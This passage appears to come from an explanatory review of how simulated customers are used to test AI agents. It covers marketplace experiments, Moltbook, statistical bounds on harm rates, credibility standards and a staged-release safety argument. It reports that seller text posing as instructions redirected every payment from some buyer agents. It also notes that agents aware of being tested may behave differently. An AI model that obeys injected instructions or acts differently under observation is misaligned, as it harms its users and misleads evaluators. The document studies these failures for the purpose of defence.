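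Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it found, at over 100 messages per customer, and its purchases still got worse. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the agent's memory and make the first offers to arrive more likely to be poor.

The agents rarely waited for a second offer. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never chose the third. In the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 agents hiring contractors chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The customer loses nothing by accepting the first offer if the others are no better. But if real agents behave this way, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

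A simulation of people would support this conclusion less directly, because the bias might belong only to the model playing the customer. In this market, the model is the product being tested, so a developer can tell it to wait for three offers and run the market again. The result still depends on the market's design, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. A market that showed all offers at once might not have the problem.

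### Misleading sellers and an unknown mix of buyers

The researchers also let some businesses mislead the buyers' agents with descriptions that contained invented awards, fake reviews, frightening claims about competitors, or text written to look like instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the most aggressive false instructions. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, false instructions could redirect every payment to the dishonest business.

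A developer therefore needs to know which models the other participants will use. Suppose some of the refund shop's customers send AI agents to argue for them. In simulation, agents built on model A win a wrongful refund in 1% of attempts, and agents built on model B in 20%. The overall rate is

r = w_A × r_A + w_B × r_B

where w is each model's share of the attempts. If a tenth of the agents use model B, the rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If six in ten use it, the rate is 12.4%. The shop can measure r_A and r_B in advance, but no number of simulated conversations will tell it the shares. The shares will also move in the wrong direction, because dishonest customers have a reason to switch to model B.

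The shop can at least test each model separately and report the worst result, which does not depend on the shares. These tests cover only the models the shop has thought of and the instructions it has written for them. Bansal and colleagues' sellers used only tactics that the researchers had written, and no agent learned from one purchase to the next.

### Learning to persuade and to resist

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains two opposing groups of agents on a simplified map of New York. In the simulation, 150 navigators try to reach their destinations while 100 persuaders try to talk them into routes past billboards, which earn advertising money. The navigators do not know who is a persuader. All the agents start as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. After each round, the researchers label the recorded behaviour as desirable or undesirable, train each group to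 produce more desirable and less undesirable behaviour, and run the simulation again.

| Navigators | Reached destination | Passed a billboard | Reached destination without passing a billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 76.0% | 17.3% |
| Round 8 | 44.7% | 70.7% | 24.0% |
| Round 10 | 57.3% | 76.0% | 18.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a best success rate of 57.3% and a susceptibility of 70.7% (the share of navigators who passed a billboard), but these figures come from different rounds. Although navigators reached their destinations most often in round 10, they passed billboards as often as untrained navigators did. Of 150 navigators, 86 arrived in round 10, up from 69 before training, but the number who arrived without passing a billboard rose only from 26 to 27.

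Some of the differences may be due to chance. With 150 navigators, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and choosing the best of several rounds tends to exaggerate a gain. The susceptibility rate also includes navigators who would have passed a billboard without persuasion.

Navigators rejected over 90% of the persuaders' individual suggestions, but 84.6% of those who rejected a suggestion at first gave in later. Susceptibility was 56.6% among navigators who had one contact with a persuader and 94.8% among those who had several. Navigators who wander for longer meet more persuaders and more billboards, so persuasion may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test that stopped after one reply would have made these agents look far safer than they were. The newspaper's vending machine similarly resisted for dozens of messages before it gave everything away.

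Because both sides changed in every round, the results do not show whether the navigators improved or the persuaders got worse. Running the round 10 navigators against the persuaders from every earlier round would show which happened. The persuaders also trained for fewer passes over the data and at half the learning rate, so they may have adapted more slowly than real opponents with money at stake. Like the trained taxpayers, they could exploit only what the simulation allowed, which was talking. All the agents came from one model family, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect its peculiarities.

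### A real market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and then an agent for each employee bargained on Slack with a budget of $100. Nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

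Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In two versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

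Magentic Marketplace had also found large differences between models, as in the real market. It is less clear whether the first-offer preference appeared there too. Some of Anthropic's agents haggled over several messages, and several buyers bid up the price of a lab-grown ruby. Public listings and turn-taking may have made offers easier to compare in Anthropic's market, but the published examples do not show how often agents accepted the first offer.

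The simulated market could not show how the agents' owners would react. People represented by Haiku got worse deals but rated them as fair as the others did (4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 is neutral). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. People who do not notice that their agent bargains badly have little reason to replace it, so weak agents may stay in a market longer than a developer would assume. Professional sellers, who track their margins, would probably notice sooner.

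An agent's instructions mattered less than its model. Agents told to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices. Agents did follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. If instructions also mattered less in other markets, developers would have an easier time testing agents, since there are fewer models than possible instructions. But the participants were colleagues and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, so nobody had an incentive to write instructions designed to cheat another agent.

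A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees in six offices trade books through agents. Participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat the agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Magentic Marketplace does not test for this problem, because its agents receive a full description of what the customer wants.

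Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again the model made more difference than the instructions. This is a practical method for developers who don't know which agents will be trading in a market. They can take real owners' wishes from one market and test how much the results depend on the other participants.

### Moltbook's agents and their owners

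The largest public population of agents so far is on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Although it is not a market, it shows which agents join when anyone can send one. More than 150,000 registered within three days. Some founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity, which many observers took as signs of independent behaviour.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to test whether agents ran on their own or were prompted by people. The software behind most agents, OpenClaw, wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, which gives the coefficient of variation. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Of 9,838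 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had values below 0.5, which suggests that they ran on their own. Another 54.8% had values above 1, which suggests that people were prompting them, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly independent agent.

Irregular timing is indirect evidence, since faulty software could also cause it, and neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles correlated with it. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, far above the usual share. This gives some support, but it shows mainly that attentive owners came back first.

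Simulated markets usually give each customer one agent, so they miss owners who run hundreds. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 agents per account. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments. If the refund shop gets a thousand polite requests from different agents, they might all come from one person trying a thousand wordings, and the shop might not be able to tell. Linking an agent to its human operator is optional on Moltbook, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

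Researchers disagree about how much the agents influence one another. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) instead reports that agents' behaviour depends mostly on a personality file that the owner writes and can edit, and hardly on feedback from others. Both could be true if owners watch which posts do well and change the file, though neither study tested this. If so, a simulation without owners would miss the main way the population learns.

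Agents had little back-and-forth conversation. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites a separate study that measured reciprocity, meaning how often agents returned each other's attention, at 4.1%. In Park's simulated town, by contrast, news of a party spread through conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether agents merely imitate human social media or have social habits unlike ours. But copying was common, and about a third of the messages in an early sample that Li cites were duplicates of viral templates. A refund trick might therefore spread among agents without discussion, as text that owners paste into their agents' files. This could take minutes, while human customers would need weeks to hear of it.

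The mix of agents also changed quickly. Over the fourteen days Li studied, the share of agents that seemed to run on their own moved between 9.2% and 47.9%, and the share of activity from the four busiest accounts fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after the site intervened. A test population copied exactly from Moltbook in the first week would have been out of date by the second.

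## What a safety claim based on simulation can support

A test with an outdated simulated population can still expose a real weakness in an agent, but passing it is poor evidence that the agent is safe. How well a simulated test supports a developer's claim depends on the claim. The table lists four claims, from least to most demanding.

| Claim | What the simulation must get right | What defeats the claim |
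|---|---|---|
| The agent can fail in this way | One situation that could occur in use | The simulation itself caused the failure |
| Version A is safer than version B | Response fidelity: people's different reactions to A and B | A bias that favours one version |
| Harm occurs at rate p | Resemblance and response fidelity, with a measured error | An unmeasured gap between simulated and real people |
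| Nobody will find a way to cause harm | Adaptation fidelity: every trick that people would discover | One trick that the simulation missed |

### Finding a failure and comparing two versions

Crude simulated customers can support the claim that an agent can fail. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list while screening new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The paper's simulated tests then flagged a faulty rule that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank could fix the rule without knowing how many of its customers have accented names.

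A failure in simulation supports the claim that the agent can fail with real customers, unless the simulation caused the failure, for example by giving the agent an order record that could not exist. An agent that suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may also take risks that it would avoid with real customers. An employee can usually check whether the failure is real by repeating the conversation on a copy of the live system. A test that finds no failures does not show that the agent cannot fail.

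A comparison between versions can survive a large error if the error is the same for both. Let b be the real failure rate minus the simulated one. Then

real difference = simulated difference + (b_A − b_B)

where each difference is A's failure rate minus B's. Suppose version A fails in 22% of simulated conversations and version B in 26%. If the simulation is 14 points too optimistic about both, the real rates are 36% and 40%, and A is still safer. But if simulated customers are especially fond of A's manner, so that b is 18 points for A and 12 for B, the real rates are 40% and 38%, and the shop has chosen the worse agent.

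A model can predict individual answers accurately and still lead to biased conclusions. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model predicted people's labels with 90% accuracy, but an analysis based on the predictions could be biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when errors are more common in one of the groups being compared. Hullman and colleagues also cite four experiments in which simulated people showed the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two misses were among the smaller effects. These results support trusting a simulated ranking only when the difference is large, as Nubank's engineers did.

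### What 10,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the refund shop runs 10,000 simulated conversations and sees no wrongful refund. If the true rate in the simulation is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 clean runs, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the simulated rate is below about 0.03%.

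The rule assumes that the runs are independent. In the Oxford medical trial, ten simulated patients with the same scenario and chatbot almost always made the same decision. If the shop's 10,000 runs are 100 scenarios repeated 100 times, and each scenario ends the same way every time, the shop has only 100 independent results and the limit is 3%.

Even with independent runs, 0.03% is a limit on what happens among simulated customers. To extend it to real ones, the shop needs to know how far the two populations can differ. Let E be anything that can happen in a conversation with the agent, such as a wrongful refund or a customer who gives up. The largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any such event is

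δ = max |P_sim(E) − P_real(E)|

which statisticians call the total variation distance. Harm is one of the events, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than δ, and therefore

p_real ≤ p_sim + δ ≤ 3/n + δ

with the same 95% confidence. Success is also an event, so the agent's success rates in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 63.6% with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulators, put δ at 14.2 percentage points or more for those simulators, leaving sampling error aside. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because picking the highest result out of 31 simulators tends to exaggerate it.

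| Evidence without a single harm | Limit on the simulated rate | Limit on the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated conversations | 0.3% | 14.5% at best |
| 10,000 simulated conversations | 0.03% | 14.23% at best |
| 1,000,000 simulated conversations | 0.0003% | 14.2% at best |
| 500 conversations with real people | – | 0.6% |

Further simulated runs reduce only the first term, which is already negligible after 10,000. Testing on 500 clean conversations with real people gives a limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, about 24 times lower. This limit applies to the kind of people in the sample and to their behaviour at the time. If the 500 were the shop's own employees, it is weak evidence about fraudsters.

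A limit of 14% means that, without further assumptions, the simulation cannot rule out harm in 14% of real conversations. It does not mean that this rate is likely. When two versions are compared and δ is 14 points for each, their simulated rates must differ by more than 28 points to guarantee that their real rates fall in the same order.

### Is δ too strict?

δ covers every event, including many that have nothing to do with harm. Nubank's experts, for example, took 84% of real conversations and 30% of simulated ones for real. That judgement is an event too, so it puts δ at about 54 points, although it may have little to do with whether the agent handles a card correctly.

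The shop could instead measure the gap only for the harm it cares about, but this requires data on how often the harm occurs with real people. To show that the real rate is within half a percentage point of a simulated rate near zero, the shop would need about 600 conversations with real people in which the harm never occurs. Those conversations would establish the 0.5% limit without the simulation.

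A record of past forecasts gives a more practical margin. In OpenAI's replay study, the worst of 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. If the shop had a similar record for its own simulator, it could multiply its limit of 0.03% by 21 to get about 0.6%. The next forecast would have only about a 5% chance of being worse than all 20 earlier ones, assuming it is a random draw from the same kind of forecasts.

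The assumption of a random draw is weakest when a developer most needs it. OpenAI's record covers harms that had already occurred in ordinary traffic and a modest change from one model to the next. A shop that replaces its staff with an AI agent for the first time has no such record, and its customers have never dealt with anything similar.

### Why δ has to be measured again

δ describes conversations, and the agent writes half of every conversation. A new agent can therefore change δ even if the simulator and the customers stay the same. At the matchmaking service, the simulator overstated parents' interest by 1 percentage point after a neutral question and by 30 after a sales pitch, so a gap measured with a patient agent would be far too small for a pushy one.

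When the Carnegie Mellon researchers repeated their comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent instead of GPT-5.2, the simulators ranked in largely the same order. This suggests that a developer may not have to choose a new simulator for every version of an agent. But a claim about a rate depends on the size of the gap, and the result does not show that the size stays the same.

People can also change while the agent does not. Suppose the shop measures δ₀ at release, and let d_t be the largest difference between the probabilities of any event in real conversations at release and at a later time t. Then

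p_real(t) ≤ 3/n + δ₀ + d_t

In the refund example, d_t is at least 1.8 points once the empty-parcel story has spread. The shop can't measure d_t before release, because the later conversations haven't happened yet.

Repeating every simulated test with people would be expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover each domain and include easy and hard tasks, and developers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same.

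### Correcting a large simulated sample with a small human one

Developers who have some human data can combine them with simulated data through a method called prediction-powered inference. Hullman and colleagues give its formula for an average:

θ = mean(Y) − λ × [mean(f) − mean(f̃)]

Here Y is the outcome for each of n real people, f is the simulator's prediction for the same people, and f̃ is its prediction for a much larger group of N other simulated people. The weight given to the simulation, λ, is chosen from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible.

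Suppose the agent fails to resolve 36% of 400 real customers' requests. The simulator predicts a failure rate of 20% for those requests and 22% for 20,000 others. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 36 − 0.5 × (20 − 22) = 37%. The simulator predicts far too few failures, but this barely affects the estimate because the error is in both predictions and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The lower prediction for the 400 requests is a hint that they were slightly easier than usual, so the estimate rises by one percentage point.

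The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual people. When N is much larger than n, the human sample becomes worth about

n / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real outcomes. With a correlation of 0.8, the 400 customers would be worth about 1,110. With 0.197, the average for the digital twins in the mega-study, they would be worth about 416.

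Published gains from adding simulated responses to human data are small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, so it took about 78 simulated decisions to match one extra human decision. In another study, which used 100 human responses to large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

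The method does not require an accurate simulator, but it does have other conditions:

- The simulated requests must come from the same mix as the real ones, or the developer must reweight them to match.
- The developer must not have trained the simulator on the people in either sample.
- Both samples must be large enough for the usual approximations, since no correction guarantees a right answer in a single small sample.

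The method assumes that customers don't change after release, so it can correct a simulator's existing bias but cannot anticipate new behaviour. It also works poorly for rare harms. If a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations, a sample of 400 real ones will probably contain none, so nobody can use it to estimate how well the simulator predicts that harm. The method therefore suits common outcomes, such as unresolved requests or complaints, better than rare harms.

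Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias reliably would be just as happy using that data alone. For a developer with a few hundred real conversations and a weak simulator, the answer will often be yes. The correction is more useful when each human conversation is expensive, as in medicine, and the simulator predicts individuals fairly well.

### The claim that nobody will find a way

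Even a perfect simulation of individual attackers would provide little support for this claim. Suppose 10,000 dishonest customers each try to trick the agent, with the same small chance q of succeeding. To keep the chance that at least one succeeds below 5%, q must be below about 0.05/10,000, or 0.0005%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 584,000 simulated attackers who all fail. In general, the simulated attackers have to outnumber the real ones by about 58 to 1.

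This calculation assumes that the simulated attackers are as inventive as real ones and that each tries something independently. Half a million copies of one language model may try only a few hundred different ideas between them. Comparison with real people can't confirm the simulated attackers' inventiveness before release, because nobody has attacked the new agent yet.

A limit built into the software can support a narrower claim. If the payment system rejects any refund above €100, no customer can get €500 in one payment, whatever they tell the agent. This claim depends on the payment code, which engineers can check directly, rather than on how customers or the agent behave. It leaves open whether customers can get many refunds of €99.

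### When a simulated pass survives in a real home

Lamps do not learn to exploit an agent, so a smart home is a simpler place to study how often a simulated pass holds in reality. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran the same commands in a smart-home simulator and in a real home with real lamps. They measured the false clearance risk, which is the probability that a test passed in simulation fails in the real home:

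FCR = Pr(real test fails | simulated test passes)

A camera provided an independent check. Before each session, the researchers tested whether its images could distinguish a lamp that was on from one that was off. When daylight or dusk made this impossible, they recorded no result, so missing evidence could not count as agreement.

The simulator passed all 240 tests of a single lamp. Whether those passes held in the real home depended on what the researchers checked.

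| What the researchers checked | Simulated passes that failed in the real home |
|---|---|
| Reported completion of the command | 240 of 240 |
| State of the lamp as reported by the software | 20 of 240 |
| Light seen by the camera shortly after the command | 42 of 240 |
| Final state, after the lamp had settled | 0 of 240 |

The camera's 42 failures all lasted less than a second and happened when the agent turned a lamp off. This is harmless for a lamp, but an agent that checks too early and moves on could leave a heater running. Similarly, an agent in the refund shop can record a refund correctly in the database even though the refund was wrong because the parcel was not empty.

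Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict which passes would fail in the real home. They grouped the earlier tests by what was checked, the type of action and the arrangement of devices. If k of n passes in a group had failed in the real home, they estimated the risk as (k + ½) / (n + 1). This gives 17.6% for 42 failures in 240 passes and 0.2% for no failures in 240, so the estimated risk is above zero even when no pass has failed.

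They fixed these estimates in advance and tested them on an arrangement they had not yet measured physically, in which a door sensor switched a lamp. For this test, the simulated passes came from a software-only version of the home. They scored each forecast by its squared error, where lower is better. In the larger of two rounds, with 96 tests, their method scored 0.088, compared with 0.317 for a forecast that trusted the simulated pass and 0.200 for one based only on the arrangement of devices. A plain table of each device's past delays did best, with 0.034. That round took place under controlled lighting, where past delays were a good guide. In the first round, under natural light, their method scored better than the table, but the difference was not statistically clear.

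The results lead to one of three decisions. A developer clears a simulated pass if the real tests support it, abstains if the evidence is missing or unreliable, and escalates if simulated passes have failed in the real home. Abstaining is also useful in customer service tests, where a developer with no human data for some group of customers might otherwise count that group as safe.

Adding a second simulator and requiring a pass from both lowered the false clearance risk only from 18.75% to 17.5%, and it did so by dropping the 40 of 160 tests that the second simulator could not run. The two simulators never disagreed on a test that both could judge. Two language models playing customers may share blind spots, since both are probably too polite. Agreement between simulators can show that a result does not depend on one model, but not that it holds for people.

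The evidence is narrow because the predictions come from one home, where the devices were lamps and sensors. At two other sites, the researchers found no false clearances in the checks they could make, because the systems there waited for a device to confirm a command before reporting it. Zhan and colleagues stress that each estimate applies only to the conditions that produced it and has to be "re-earned" when any of them changes. When an agent serves customers, those conditions change even if the agent stays the same.

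### Credibility standards from medicine and spaceflight

Engineers in other fields have long had to decide when to trust a simulation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements for simulations that inform the agency's decisions. NASA developed the standard in response to a 2004 report and also considered findings from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

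The standard has users judge how critical a simulation is by the consequences of the decision and how much the simulation influences it. A simulation that is the only evidence for a dangerous decision needs the most support. The standard has separate assessments for the simulation and for a particular result. The first covers the simulation's data, checks of the code, comparison with reality, technical review and management. The second covers whether the use is appropriate, where the inputs came from, how uncertain the result is and how much it changes when the assumptions change.

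NASA-STD-7009B rates each factor from 0 to 4, where 0 means insufficient evidence, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software company Validas. The top level for comparison with reality requires all the simulation's outputs to agree well with data from the real system across its full range of operation. A simulated population can't reach that level before the agent is released, because the full range includes what customers do after they have learned how the agent behaves.

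A high level is also not an estimate of error. NASA (2010) explains in a presentation that the scale rates how rigorous the work was and "does not purport to measure credibility", on the premise that more rigorous work usually gives more credible results. A developer could therefore follow every procedure carefully and still have a δ of 14 points. The standard's accompanying handbook now includes guidance on applying it to AI models (NASA, 2026).

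The US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends how companies should support the simulations in their applications, with the evidence matched to the risk. *Computational modeling and simulation* (Mezher, 2022) reports that the draft guidance set out nine steps and relied heavily on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The central idea is the "context of use", the specific question the simulation will help answer. A commentary with the same title as the guidance (Lenz, 2022) quotes the agency's complaint that applications often give no clear reason to trust a model in that context.

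For simulated customers, "we use this simulator to choose which of two agents reads the returns policy more accurately" is a context of use, while "our simulator resembles real users" is not. The same simulator could be good enough for that choice but useless for predicting how often customers will lie.

The FDA guidance covers simulations based on physics or known mechanisms, such as a model of the stress on a heart valve. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out. A developer who tests a medical chatbot on patients played by a language model can borrow the method, but cannot claim that the guidance supports the result. The exclusion makes sense because a valve obeys the same physical laws after its design changes, while patients may react differently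 to each new chatbot. The same problem with people's reactions arises under the European rules for automated vehicles.

### A proposed certificate for company agents

Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate for AI agents in regulated industries such as banking and health care. A company first defines what the agent may do, which subjects it may handle, which rules it must never break and how independently it may act. Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its regulations. An agent is approved if it passes at least 95% of the scenarios, needs a person's approval if it passes 80% to 95%, and is blocked if it passes less than 80%.

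The certificate covers one version of the code, the model and the industry description, and a change to any of them invalidates it. It also expires after a set time. This addresses part of the δ problem well, because evidence about one agent doesn't automatically carry over to the next. But customers can learn a trick while the certified versions stay the same, and the certificate would then remain valid until it expired.

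The thresholds have no demonstrated connection to harm. Tuan and Sanyal call them illustrative, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%. A pass rate also gives every scenario equal weight. With the pilot's 30 scenarios, an agent that failed only one would have a pass rate of 96.7% and be approved, even if that failure were the empty-parcel story and every dishonest customer could repeat it. An agent that passed all 30 could still have a failure rate of nearly 10% in the simulation, by the exact version of the rule of three.

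The pilot tested the scenarios more than the agents. The proposed method covered an average of 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, short of the 95% needed for a valid certificate. It did better than a method that combined personas with scenario types (33.1%), but not significantly better than just naming the agent's role and industry. The researchers also planted 25 faults in agents. The proposed method's scenarios caught about 40% of them and the other methods caught between 48% and 57%, but these differences were not significant.

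A language model from the same family as one of the generators judged all the results, and one author designed both the industry descriptions and the list of requirements used to check them. That author also founded the company that develops the platform. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all of this and plan to have independent experts check the list.

One proposal places simulation at the bottom of a five-level scale of evidence, below live monitoring and mathematical proof. It includes a monitor that checks each action of a released agent against fixed rules and can pause the agent, undo the action or call a person. The most useful next step would be to record how often agents with different pass rates cause incidents after release, because only those records would show what the 95% threshold means in practice.

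### An example safety argument

The refund shop can combine the different kinds of evidence to support a limited claim: if a new trick raises wrongful refunds from 0.2% of requests to between 2% and 10%, staff will very probably stop it before the shop has lost €5,000. The shop releases the agent in stages, first at 50 requests a day and then at 1,000, and the average refund is €40. The argument has five premises.

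**Premise 1. Customers will deal with the same agent that the shop tested.** The shop records the model version, instructions and tools, and allows no changes without new tests. A critic may object that the model's supplier can update it without notice, or that an employee may adjust the instructions after a complaint. The shop can reply that it uses a fixed version of the model and that its software will not start the agent if anything differs from the record. After any change, the shop repeats the tests with real people as well as simulated ones, because δ may have changed too.

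**Premise 2: the agent resists the tricks that the shop knows about.** This premise covers only the 40 tricks on the shop's list, which include false stories and forged company documents. The shop runs each trick 250 times with simulated customers. If the agent never gives in, the rule of three limits the simulated success rate to 1.2% for each trick. Simulated fraudsters are too polite and give up too early, so the shop also pays people to try the same tricks for as long as they like. It uses the simulated runs to find and fix failures, not to forecast how often fraud will succeed.

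**Premise 3: wrongful refunds are rare at the time of release.** In the first ten days, the agent handles 500 real requests, and staff check every refund before the shop pays it. If none is wrongful, the limit is 0.6%. Staff can't tell from a conversation whether a parcel was empty, so the shop needs independent evidence, as Zhan and colleagues did, and uses the parcel weight recorded by the courier. If 100 of the 500 parcels have no recorded weight, the shop counts those requests as unknown. The remaining 400 give a limit of 0.75%, and staff continue to decide the cases without a recorded weight.

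**Premise 4: no customer can cause a large loss at once.** The payment software rejects any refund above €100 and passes requests to staff when the day's total is unusually high. The agent can't change these limits. They don't protect honest customers, who may be wrongly refused. The €5,000 claim doesn't cover that harm, so it needs its own evidence. To collect it, the shop lets any refused customer appeal to a person and tracks how many appeals succeed.

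**Premise 5: staff will notice a new trick quickly.** Once the agent handles 1,000 requests a day, staff check a random 100 of them each day and pause the agent if they find three or more wrongful refunds within two days. At the original rate of 0.2%, chance alone would trigger a pause in about 0.8% of two-day periods. If a trick raises the rate to 2%, the shop loses €800 a day. Staff then have about a 76% chance of pausing the agent within two days and about a 94% chance within four days, when the loss would be €3,200. At 10%, the shop loses €4,000 a day, but the first day's sample would contain about ten wrongful refunds, so staff would almost certainly pause the agent that evening.

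This premise could fail if fraudsters find a trick early and keep it secret until the shop relies on the agent more heavily. A staged release does not prevent this, since a small trial may never attract the people who would exploit a large one. The shop's checks continue at every stage and don't depend on when the trick appears, but their number has to grow with the number of requests. If the shop moves to 10,000 requests a day and still checks only 100, a trick used in 2% of requests takes as long to detect but costs ten times as much, about €32,000 in four days. The shop could keep the loss near its original level by checking 1,000 requests a day and pausing the agent sooner.

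The check can also miss a trick that stays small. At 1%, the rule detects it in only about a third of two-day periods, while the shop loses €400 a day. The claim therefore covers only tricks at 2% or above, and the shop has to decide whether it can afford the smaller losses.

The argument also relies on the harm being something the shop can tolerate and partly reverse. The same argument would fail for a medical chatbot that tells someone with bleeding around the brain to lie down, because monitoring would detect the failure only after a patient had been harmed. The developer of such a chatbot needs much stronger evidence before release, including trials in which doctors check the advice before patients act on it.
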